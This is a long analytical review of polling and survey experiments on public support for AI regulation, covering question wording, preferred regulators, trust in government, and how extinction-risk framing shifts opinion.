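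Probably few of these people had extinction in mind. Across two rounds, Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas, from medical research to household bills, but these did not include extinction or loss of control. Expectations were most negative for privacy (69%), children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%). A strict privacy law might satisfy many of the 68% without addressing the risk of extinction.

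### Why other polls give different totals

The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked more bluntly whether the government "is doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not". In March 2026, 74% said it was not and 13% said it was. In Annenberg's survey, conducted at almost the same time, 34% of respondents chose "about the right amount" or "too much". Among people with an opinion, 85% in Quinnipiac's poll and 66% in Annenberg's said the government was doing too little.

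Much of that gap probably comes from the middle answer, "about the right amount," which is an easy choice for someone with no strong complaint, whereas saying the government is "doing enough" sounds like praise. Quinnipiac also interviewed people by phone, and 13% gave no answer, compared with 1% in Annenberg's mostly online survey.

Quinnipiac's figure was up 5 points from 69% in April 2025. The March poll had 1,397 respondents and a margin of error of 3.3 points, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. If the earlier poll was about as precise, the margin of error for the change is 4.7 points, so the rise is at the edge of what chance could produce.

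Answers are quite different when people are asked about future rules. The Shorenstein Center's *AI across America* (2025) describes a survey of nearly 21,000 people by the Civic Health and Institutions Project (CHIP50), a sample large enough to compare states. In it, 41% said federal rules would not go far enough, and 27% said they would go too far, more than three times the 8% who answered "too much" in Annenberg's survey.

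The two results can both be right, because one is a verdict on what the government has done and the other a forecast of what it will do. Carol, the hypothetical respondent who distrusts the federal government but wants independent standards, could tell Annenberg that the amount of regulation so far is about right and tell CHIP50 that future federal rules will go too far. Some people may even think that the government has done too little and will overreact later. Pew's 2024 survey came out between the two, with 58% choosing "not far enough" and 21% "too far", according to RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*

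In the CBS News poll of May 2026, 47% said government policy probably would not ensure appropriate use of AI, and 20% said it certainly would not. Since most of the doubters were not certain, a sizeable share of them might change their minds if Congress passed AI legislation.

### Who should do the regulating

Far more people agree that somebody should act than agree on who should. In the first Annenberg round, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% preferred the states, and a third weren't sure. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, 28% chose the tech industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

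The support for the tech industry is odd, given how few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies. A later Fox News poll, reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026), suggests one explanation. In that poll, 54% of registered voters said the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility for regulation, and 51% said the same of the federal government. "Responsibility" can mean a duty to fix the problems one causes as well as the authority to set rules, and someone who distrusts AI companies could easily assign them that duty.

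When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine how advanced AI develops, respondents favoured international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations over companies. Many people seem to want oversight by someone who is neither a politician nor an executive, so a person who says the government is doing "too little" isn't necessarily asking for the current administration to have more power.

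### From safety standards to a ban

Nearly everyone supports the mildest proposals. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 91% of Americans thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI systems, including 74% who called it very important. But "guardrails" could mean almost anything, and Trump has also said that he doesn't mind them. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards and only 9% opposed them. That result is more informative because the question included a drawback, slower development, and specified independent checking.

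Most Americans also think that AI is developing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll of 24 to 28 September, 64% of adults said so, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8% wanted it faster. In January, 6 in 10 registered voters had told Fox News that the use of AI was moving too quickly (Fox News, *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*). The polls differ in wording and sample, but their similar results suggest that the warnings of early September did not greatly change opinion about the pace.

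Poll results vary much more on whether to stop AI development. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News similarly reported from a poll that month that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Yet in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of 2,000 adults supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe.

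The table also includes a ban on new AI research, which the polling firm Public First asked about in a 2024 American survey. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey.

| Measure | Poll | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 86% |
| Slow, heavily regulated development | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 73% |
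| Immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 64% |
| Slowing down, as one of four options | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 47% |
| Stopping until safety can be evaluated, as one of four options | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 30% |
| Banning new AI research now | Dupont and colleagues, 2024 | 22% |
| Never developing expert-level AI | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 17% |

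Neither timing nor strictness can explain why 64% backed a pause in one poll and only 30% backed a stop in the other. The poll with the 30% figure came a year later, after the September warnings, which should if anything have raised support for stopping. Its condition was also easier to meet, since a company can have a system evaluated long before anyone can prove that it is safe.

The most likely explanation is that Quinnipiac's respondents had to pick one option. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 73% supported slow, regulated development and 64% supported a pause, so at least 37% must have supported both. If forced to choose, many of those people would presumably settle for slowing down. On this reading, about 30% of Americans would most like development to stop, and up to another third would go along with stopping. A pause might therefore meet less resistance than the 30% suggests,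 though slowing development would also satisfy some of the 64% who support a pause.

Answer formats can easily make a difference of this size. *AI Safety Paper* (Dupont, 2023) reports British polling for Public First. When asked which technologies on a list were likely within 30 years, 43% of people picked a computer program as intelligent as a human. When a second poll asked about it directly, 72% said it was likely.

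Very few people want a permanent ban. Public First asked respondents whether each policy should happen now, might become necessary later, or was a bad idea. In that survey, 22% wanted to ban new AI research immediately, and 35% called a ban a bad idea. Many wanted milder measures immediately, such as making companies legally liable for harm (64%) and creating an international body to monitor AI safety (59%). But 60% of all respondents also agreed that the country should move cautiously before creating new AI laws. So at least 24% wanted liability now and also agreed that lawmakers shouldn't rush, which suggests that people readily agree with statements that sound sensible.

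### What happens when the question names a price

People seem quite willing to accept slower AI development. In a 2025 Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% preferred speed even if it led to mistakes (Axios' *Americans to business* (2025)). The question is fairly even-handed, since each answer mentions a drawback. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% similarly favored standards that might slow development.

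Most Americans also put protection from AI ahead of innovation when polls ask them to choose. In the Fox News poll of May 2026, 80% said regulation should prioritise protecting the public over promoting innovation, and 19% said the reverse. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a narrower majority, with 59% in favour of strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% in favour of minimal regulation to promote innovation. The majority may be narrower because supporting strict regulation is a stronger commitment than wanting to protect the public, and because 16% of the Rutgers respondents chose neither side.

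Competition with China is a harder test of public support for slowing AI development. It is also the most realistic test, because Trump's main argument against slowing down is that China would gain an advantage. Two polls presented this choice to voters in different ways, though the questions look similar.

| | Dupont and colleagues, 2024 | Balara, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The cautious answer | Develop AI responsibly, even if this means slowing down and letting countries like China take the lead | Develop AI carefully to manage potential risks |
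| The fast answer | Develop AI rapidly to stay at the frontier and have the most powerful systems | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China |
| Chose the cautious answer | 35% | About 80% |
| Chose the fast answer | 43% | About 20% |

The Fox News poll presented China only as a reason to go fast, and caution appeared to have no downside. Public First's cautious answer included losing the lead. Public First also allowed "don't know" answers, which about 22% of people gave. Excluding them raises support for caution only to 45%, still about 35 points below the Fox News figure.

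Some of the difference must be due to time, since the polls were more than a year and a half apart and worry about AI was growing. Fox News also polled registered voters, while Public First polled all adults. But these differences are unlikely to account for all 35 points, and the stated trade-off is the most likely explanation for most of the rest. A pollster could test this by splitting one sample at random and asking each half a different version of the question.

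Americans don't treat competition with China as an overriding goal when they rate it on its own. Ortutay and Sanders report that in the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 gave high importance to keeping AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. Support for competing is rather weak until a question describes China winning, and even then many people still prefer caution. One Republican in Public First's survey wrote that "we can deal with China better than the threat of AI amok", while another argued that countries without limits would overtake one that had them.

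These questions leave out the option most attractive to someone worried about extinction, which is for both countries to slow down together. But Balara reports that only 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination and six in ten Republicans opposed it, a much wider partisan split than on whether protecting the public should come first.

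### Polls that advocacy groups pay for or promote

Campaigners publish many of the most quoted figures on AI policy, but on simple questions their results are mostly in line with those of other pollsters. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a collection of results from an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, includes a finding that 77% of voters think the government should do more to regulate AI. Quinnipiac, which doesn't campaign for stricter rules, found that 74% said the government wasn't doing enough.

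The memo also cites a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, in which 72% of voters preferred slowing AI down, and a March 2026 Ipsos survey, in which 66% agreed that development needs to slow. The sponsored poll's figure is somewhat higher, but the two polls are nearly three years apart. The Harris poll's 77% was higher than either.

The sampling in the sponsored polls doesn't seem unusually careless either. *AI Toplines* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, states a margin of error of 4.2 points for 1,007 likely voters, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) states 4.7 for 1,004. Before any adjustment for weighting, a sample of a thousand has a margin of 3.1 points, so these figures imply design effects of about 1.9 and 2.3. The Fox News poll of 1,001 voters looks more precise, with a margin of 3 points, but that figure appears to leave out the weighting. Both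 sponsored polls used web panels, though, and their margins don't cover the biases of those panels.

Sponsors have more influence over the questions and the summary. The Future of Life Institute announced that only 5% of Americans support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". That figure seems to count the people who wanted advanced AI developed "as quickly as possible", which someone content with the present pace may not have wanted. When AP-NORC asked about the pace a year later, 27% said it was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Opinion had probably become more negative by then, so 5% looks like a serious underestimate of how many people were satisfied.

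Question order may also affect the answers. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a poll for another advocacy group, asked whether AI could be used to develop biological or nuclear weapons or to blackmail people, and 63% of respondents said it could. The next question listed was whether companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them. Respondents who had just thought about nuclear weapons had an extra reason to say yes. The effect may be small, since changing the question order made no difference to YouGov's extinction figure in 2023, but a poll meant to measure support for safety testing would do better to ask about it first.

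The Program for Public Consultation (2025), a research group at the University of Maryland, briefs respondents on the benefits of AI and the concerns about it throughout its questionnaire. This is a reasonable way to find out what people would want if they knew more, but a worse guide to what they want now. The Future of Life Institute's survey has the same limitation, because it described "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI to people before asking whether anyone should build them.

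Choosing which results to circulate is probably the larger problem. A reader who saw only Public Citizen's memo would learn, correctly, that voters want more regulation by wide margins, but not that a plurality once preferred staying at the frontier to letting China lead. Selection can work in the other direction too. Public First's report opens with a foreword by Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, who argues that the United States must stay at the frontier of AI development. The report still found majorities for legal liability and for making companies disclose their safety testing, so support for those rules doesn't appear only in polls published by advocates of regulation.

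### Britain and Australia

The closest comparison from outside the United States comes from Britain and uses the 2023 statement on extinction risk. In October 2023 Dupont reported that 48% of Britons agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and 12% disagreed. Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. More people took neither side in Britain (40%) than in the United States (15%). Among those who did take a side, 80% of Britons and 69% of Americans agreed.

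Support appeared even higher in Australia. Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024), in *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*, surveyed 1,141 people in January and February 2024 and asked about preventing "catastrophic risks" from advanced AI. This statement was easier to accept than the British one because a catastrophe can fall well short of extinction. The 80% also matches the level of support among Britons who took a side, so part of the apparent gap between the countries could come from how easily each survey let people stay neutral.

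In the Australian survey, 86% wanted a new regulator for AI, comparable to the one that approves medicines, and nine in ten wanted Australia to play a leading role in international efforts to regulate it. About two-thirds supported a six-month pause to let regulators catch up. That is close to the Future of Life Institute's 64%, although a temporary pause should be easier to support than one that lasts until someone proves AI safe.

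Noetel and colleagues also report that Australians ranked preventing "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes from AI" as the top priority for government action, ahead of spreading AI's benefits. The ranking compared only goals for AI policy, so it doesn't show that Australians would put AI ahead of housing or hospitals.

The researchers contrast these answers with the Australian government's interim plan of January 2024, which relied on voluntary safety standards and labels, and conclude that the government needs to do more. The results do show a gap between the plan and what people wanted. But few respondents can have known much about the plan, which came out the same month the survey began, so the results are weak evidence of whether Australians thought their government was taking the danger seriously.

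## Whether distrust of government weakens support for regulation

Most Americans lack confidence in their government to regulate AI, and most also think it should have done more. In a Pew Research Center survey in February 2026, 67% lacked confidence, and in an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey at about the same time, 65% said the government had done too little. At least 32% of adults must therefore hold both views, which is nearly half of those who lack confidence.

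Distrust doesn't stop people from wanting regulation, but they might want more of it if they trusted the government. The studies that test this suggest that distrust has a small effect at most, and that fear of AI matters more.

### Two expectations

It is reasonable to expect distrust to reduce support for regulation, since someone who thinks the government is incompetent, or too friendly with AI companies, has little reason to give it more power. Research on climate policy fits this expectation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which people who trusted their government were more willing to accept environmental taxes and bans.

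Research on business regulation, by contrast, links distrust to greater support for regulation. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) compared up to 57 countries and found more regulation where people trusted each other less. Distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in the number of steps needed to open a business legally, though the link did not hold among poor countries. Distrustful people also wanted more government control of the economy, even when they knew that the government was corrupt. Aghion and colleagues argue that people who expect business owners to cheat or pollute would rather have corrupt officials in charge than nobody.

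By the same reasoning, someone could distrust Congress and still want it to control OpenAI and Google. But the comparison with ordinary business has limits, because a corrupt inspector who stops half the polluters still reduces pollution, whereas a regulator that stops most dangerous AI systems might not prevent extinction.

### An experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested what kind of AI regulation people prefer. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

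The main part of the study was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals: three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. One pair might look like this:

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The regulation would strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
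| Who would develop it | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where it would apply | National level | International level |

Someone may pick Proposal 1 for its focus on safety, the government's role or its national scope, and a single choice can't show which. But the features varied at random across about 128,000 pairs, so safety proposals were as likely as innovation proposals to involve the government or to be national. If people chose safety proposals more often, the focus on safety must be the reason.

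People chose about 56% of the proposals that aimed at safety and 44% of those that aimed at innovation. They also preferred government authorities to technology firms, and international rules to national ones, but by only about 3 percentage points each.

These gaps somewhat understate people's preferences, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. When the aims differed, people must have picked safety about 61% of the time (0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × 61% ≈ 56%). By the same calculation, they picked the government over firms only about 52% or 53% of the time when they had that choice.

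The order of the proposals mattered more than who would develop them. The first proposal in a pair won 56% of the time, whatever its features. This suggests that many people didn't feel strongly about who should regulate. It doesn't bias the results, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions.

The table shows the gaps by country in percentage points. A minus sign means people preferred the second option, and "n.s." means the gap is not statistically significant.

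| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Germany | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| United States | 17 | 3 | 0 (n.s.) |
| South Africa | 14 | −3 (n.s.) | 7 |
| Brazil | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| India | 3 (n.s.) | 2 (n.s.) | 5 |
| China | 1 (n.s.) | 10 | −4 |

Brazil was the only country where people clearly preferred technology firms to the government. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people are more open to private regulators where the state is poorly equipped to govern complex technology. China had the strongest preference for government authorities, but people there may not feel safe saying otherwise.

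The safety preferences in India and China become statistically significant without the survey weights. The weights have a large effect in India because the panel included so few less-educated people that some of them counted 17 times as much as the average respondent.

None of the proposals was about extinction. The warfare questions came closest, since their introduction mentioned arms races and weapons that operate with little or no human oversight. The preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, at 5 points, compared with about 2 for policing and the workplace. For the workplace, people had no clear preference between government and firms.

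### Fear and trust in the same survey

Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people how strongly they agreed that "AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7. The average answer was 5.3. They then used a regression to estimate how answers varied with perceived risk and trust among people from the same country, adjusting for traits such as age, education and income.

People who saw AI mainly as a risk to society scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity. People with high confidence in their government scored only 0.12 points higher than those with low confidence, with a margin of error of about 0.15 points. The true difference could therefore easily be zero and is unlikely to be much more than a quarter of a point.

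This is fairly good evidence that distrust does little to weaken support for regulation in general. But Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this analysis before collecting the data, and they describe it as exploratory. The statement also doesn't specify who would regulate, so Carol, the hypothetical respondent who distrusts the federal government but wants independent safety standards, could strongly agree with it.

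Across the whole sample, perceived risk correlated only weakly with support for regulation (0.11), though more than trust in government did (0.06). High education, high income and being over 65 each raised support about as much as seeing AI as a risk. People who saw AI as neither an opportunity nor a risk supported regulation 0.21 points less than those who saw an opportunity, perhaps because they had thought less about the subject.

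The experiment gives clearer evidence that fear affects what people want. As Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted, people who saw more risk more strongly preferred safety over innovation.

Comparing countries doesn't suggest that distrust weakens support either. In a KPMG study reported by Axios in 2023, confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI was 45% in Britain, 49% in the United States, 70% in India and 86% in China. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, average support for regulation was 5.5 in Britain, 5.4 in the United States, 4.8 in India and 5.6 in China. Four countries are too few to establish a pattern, but people in the two with the least confidence still want regulation.

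### Support for slowing and banning AI

Bullock and colleagues surveyed 1,099 American adults about tougher measures from May to July 2023. Three questions covered slowing down AI development, and three covered bans on AI that is smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on sentient AI. The researchers measured perceived risk with four statements, including "AI is likely to cause human extinction", but averaged the answers, so the results don't show the effect of fearing extinction specifically.

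The paper concludes that people with more trust in government are more supportive of both slowing and banning AI, but only once other attitudes are adjusted for. Before any adjustment, people who distrusted governments were more likely to want restrictions. The correlation between trust in governments and support was −0.28 for slowing AI and −0.20 for bans.

The direction changes because people who trust one institution tend to trust others. Trust in governments correlated with trust in AI companies (0.68) and with trust in AI itself (0.62). People who trust the companies see less need to restrain them. The made-up figures below, for 200 people, show how this can reverse a result.

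| Support for slowing AI | Trust the government | Distrust the government |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI companies | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Distrust AI companies | 16 of 20 (80%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Everyone | 48 of 100 (48%) | 62 of 100 (62%) |

Overall, people who distrust the government are 14 points more likely to support slowing AI, but among people with the same opinion of AI companies, they are 10 points less likely to support it.

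In the real data, the effect after adjustment is small. People who score one standard deviation higher on trust in governments (about 1.8 points on a seven-point scale) score 0.08 standard deviations higher on support for slowing AI, or about an eighth of a point on the seven-point scale. People who score one standard deviation higher on perceived risk score about 0.8 points higher on support.

The unadjusted figures are the better guide to whether distrustful voters will oppose a slowdown, and they suggest that these voters won't. The adjusted figures are more useful for predicting what would happen if people lost trust in the government but kept the same opinions of AI and its makers. Support might then fall slightly, although a single survey can't show that trust causes support.

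Doubts about whether the government is able to regulate AI may matter more than distrust. In their main analysis, Bullock and colleagues combined the trust question with two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. The adjusted effect on support for slowing AI was 0.16 standard deviations, twice as large as with the trust question alone. People may see little point in supporting rules they think nobody can enforce.

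*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that distrust of institutions did not necessarily predict opposition to developing AI. Its survey measured trust in institutions to act in the public interest, and the paper recommends that later surveys also measure trust in their competence and honesty separately.

Agreement bias may somewhat exaggerate the effect of perceived risk in the 2023 survey, because it could raise people's scores on both perceived risk and support for bans. One of the three questions about slowing AI was worded in the opposite direction, which reduces this problem, and the effect was indeed a little smaller on that question.

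### German views of the EU's AI law

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. It used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the answers to different questions depend on each other, with probabilities estimated from the data. The best predictor of whether people wanted legal requirements for AI was their opinion of the EU's AI law, then still a proposal.

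Most people who thought the EU law was not strict enough still supported regulation. Among them, 93% supported legal requirements, compared with 92% of those who thought the law was appropriate and 73% of those who thought it was too strict.

Cremaschi and colleagues report that opinions of the EU law explain 32.9% of the variance in support, but this overstates their importance. The paper's formula divides the variance of the group averages by the variance of the individual answers. Applied to the published percentages, it gives 0.0040 / 0.0897, or about 4.5%. The 32.9% appears to be a share of the variation that the network can predict, which is only a small part of the total.

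About 77% of respondents had not heard of the EU law, so many of their opinions about it were probably opinions about AI. Fear that AI would become uncontrollable was by far the best predictor of what people thought of the law. The survey had no question on trust in government, so it doesn't show whether Germans who found the law too weak trusted the EU to strengthen it or expected nothing better from politicians.

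### Why the findings on trust differ

Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant effect of trust in government, while Bullock and colleagues found a small positive one after adjustment. In Bullock and colleagues' American study, a score of 6 rather than 2 on the trust scale was associated with about 0.28 points more support for slowing AI. The two results are closer than they sound, because this estimate is at the top of the range that Lundgren and Tallberg's margin of error allows and has a wide margin of error itself.

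The unadjusted correlations differ more, at 0.06 in the seven countries and −0.28 in the United States. Different control variables can't explain this gap, because neither correlation adjusts for any.

The wording of the trust questions may explain some of it. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about confidence in the national government in general. People who took the American survey read that "AI systems include many different parts" and said how far they trusted governments as one of those parts. Some may have answered based on their feelings about AI, which would make people who dislike AI look distrustful of government.

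The surveys also asked about different policies. Almost anyone can agree that AI requires regulation, while slowing or banning AI appeals mainly to people who are worried about it. In the American study, the adjusted effect of trust was no larger for bans than for slowing AI, though one might expect trust to matter most for bans, since only a powerful government could enforce one.

Differences between countries could also hide an effect. Lundgren and Tallberg's regression estimates a single effect of trust for all seven countries, so a positive effect in one country and a negative effect in another could cancel out. Confidence in the government may also mean something different in China, where many people strongly support both the government and regulation.

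The American results may also be out of date. They come from 2023, before Democrats became both more worried about AI than Republicans and less confident in the government to regulate it. Fear and distrust now occur more often in the same people, so a new survey would probably find an even stronger unadjusted link between distrust and support for restrictions.

### Which regulator people want

Distrust may affect whom people want as a regulator more than whether they want regulation. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people with more confidence in their government more strongly preferred government authorities to technology firms. People who trusted technology companies preferred the government only slightly. These comparisons were exploratory, and Lundgren and Tallberg don't report whether the differences between the groups are statistically significant.

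Preferences also differed clearly by social position. People with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job preferred government authorities about 9 points more strongly, and safety about 9 points less strongly, than people with none of these advantages. If senior officials resemble this group, they may favour government control more than most voters do, but be less keen on putting safety first.

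The experiment offered only a choice between government authorities and technology firms, so it left out the regulators that distrustful people may like best. According to Fathom's *Insights Report 2025* (2025), 56% of Americans trust independent experts to govern AI, 50% trust technology companies and 35% trust the federal government. Trust in experts was similar across parties, so a change of president might affect it less than it affects trust in the federal government.

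Fathom argues for new approaches to AI governance, so this result helps its case, but Gallup also found that most Americans favour testing by independent experts. The 50% for technology companies is more surprising because few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies, though respondents may have been thinking of a wider range of firms.

In October 2023, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked 396 American voters who should manage most of the risks from advanced AI. More than half chose a single option that combined international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations. About 26% chose the companies that develop AI, which leaves less than a quarter for national governments. The margin of error is about 8 points after weighting, so it isn't clear whether companies or governments came second.

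In the same study, about 15% of AI experts chose to rely on companies, a smaller share than among voters, and experts were more willing than voters to rely on national governments. Distrust of government therefore seems to lead some voters to rely on companies instead, which would be a strange choice for those who think the companies are creating the danger.

The support for international bodies seems to conflict with Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that Americans had no preference between national and international rules. One likely reason is that the international option in the earlier survey also included non-governmental organisations, so it attracted anyone who wanted neither a national government nor a company in charge. The voters had also just rated 18 dangers, including human extinction and war between the United States and China, which may have made national rules look inadequate.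 However, Americans in the later study had no significant preference for international rules even on AI in warfare.

Voters who want an international or independent regulator still have to trust governments. Governments negotiate treaties and have to enforce them at home, and an expert body has no legal power over AI companies unless a legislature grants it.

An experiment could measure how much the choice of regulator matters by describing the same rules against extinction risk to all respondents and varying only who enforces them: the current administration, an independent agency, an international body or AI companies. If distrust mainly affects which regulator people prefer, distrustful people should support the rules about as much as everyone else when an independent agency enforces them, but much less when the administration does.

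## How the framing of AI risk changes support for regulation

Reading about human extinction from AI makes people rate AI as more capable of causing it. But when researchers test which messages would get people to act, messages about extinction come last, well behind those about jobs, children and the environment. Extinction messages may still win support for regulation, because people can want a rule without being willing to do something about it.

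### What a framing experiment can show

Framing means describing the same subject in different terms, for example presenting AI as a threat to jobs or as a threat to human survival. In a framing experiment, researchers give different texts to random groups and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the groups are random, any difference in their answers that is too large to be luck must come from the texts. If 60% of people who read nothing want a new AI regulator, and 66% of people who read about extinction do, the text raised support by 6 points.

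Researchers measure three main outcomes: worry, support for a rule, and willingness to act. Dan, the hypothetical respondent who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand, might worry more after reading about the risk but still not sign a petition. He might also have supported safety testing before reading anything, so no text could turn him into a supporter. This limits how much framing can raise support for popular rules. If 86% of people already back independent safety standards, a message can add at most 14 points.

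### Worry about extinction and present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether extinction stories make people worry less about present problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 of them British. One group read five headlines about threats to humanity's existence, each with a short lead text. Other groups read about present harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

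The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one point. On a ten-point scale, the rise in June was only 0.31 points, which could have been due to chance after adjusting for the number of tests. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance, and three or four of 69 tests would look significant by luck even if the headlines had no effect.

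The strongest sign of distraction came in May, when people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After adjustment, this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The June experiment had more participants (4,800 instead of 3,000), and each rated more statements. In that experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Whichever headlines they read, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

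The article shows that extinction headlines slightly raise worry without consistently reducing other worries. The earlier experiments also measured support for a petition and for AI policies, but the article doesn't report those results, so it doesn't show whether the headlines change what people want from their government.

Spending an evening on the subject may have a larger effect than reading a few headlines. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

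Of about 180 people who attended, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from about 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%. Most (61%) chose the same range both times.

Estimates changed most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one, for an average rise of 12 points. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

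These results are weak evidence about the general public. People who attend a talk with that title are unusually interested in the subject, and 93% of this audience agreed beforehand that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates asked about the same statement in a 2024 survey. There was also no control group, so some of the rise may have come from answering the same question twice, or from feeling that it was polite to agree with the speaker. Soares, who argued the case on stage, also co-wrote the paper that measured how persuasive the event was.

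Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because they weren't convinced. If all 40 had stayed and kept their original estimates, the average rise would have been about 4 points instead of 6.

For this question, respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so someone who trusted the government to intervene could still give a high estimate. The event may have changed how dangerous people think unregulated AI would be without changing what they expect from their government.

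### Support for regulation

A message can raise support for government action without making people more willing to act themselves. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, found this with messages about jobs. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They randomly assigned people to read one of three statements about automation and AI by an invented politician, or to a control group that read nothing. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and lower wages and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The balanced statement combined the two.

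The table shows the control group's answers and how far each statement moved them, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 (not significant) |

The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy and 6.3 in the United States. In Germany the rise was 2.7 points, which could be due to chance.

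The pessimistic statement had a weaker effect on support for particular rules. Among the 10,877 people who said they had paid attention, it raised support for constraints on big technology companies by 2.5 points, compared with 2.4 for the optimistic statement and 4.8 for the balanced one. Bringing up the subject seems to have mattered more than making it sound frightening.

The effects also faded. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, those who had read different statements no longer differed in whether they wanted politicians to intervene. An American election and the fall of the German government had happened in between, so people had plenty of other politics to think about. Still, a single message that wears off within weeks won't do much for a law that takes years to pass, so a campaign would have to keep repeating it.

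Messages about energy have a small effect on support for rules too. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 American adults either a text about AI's energy use, a text about its environmental benefits, or no text. People then rated their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies from −100 to 100. The control group averaged about 42, and the text on energy use raised this by 5.4 points. The increase is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which checks for a rise but not a fall. That test is reasonable because the researchers had predicted a rise, but the evidence is still fairly thin.

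Although the same text was only about energy, it lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points. If one complaint about AI tends to lower people's opinion of AI as a whole, a campaign about electricity could also make them more receptive to warnings about extinction.

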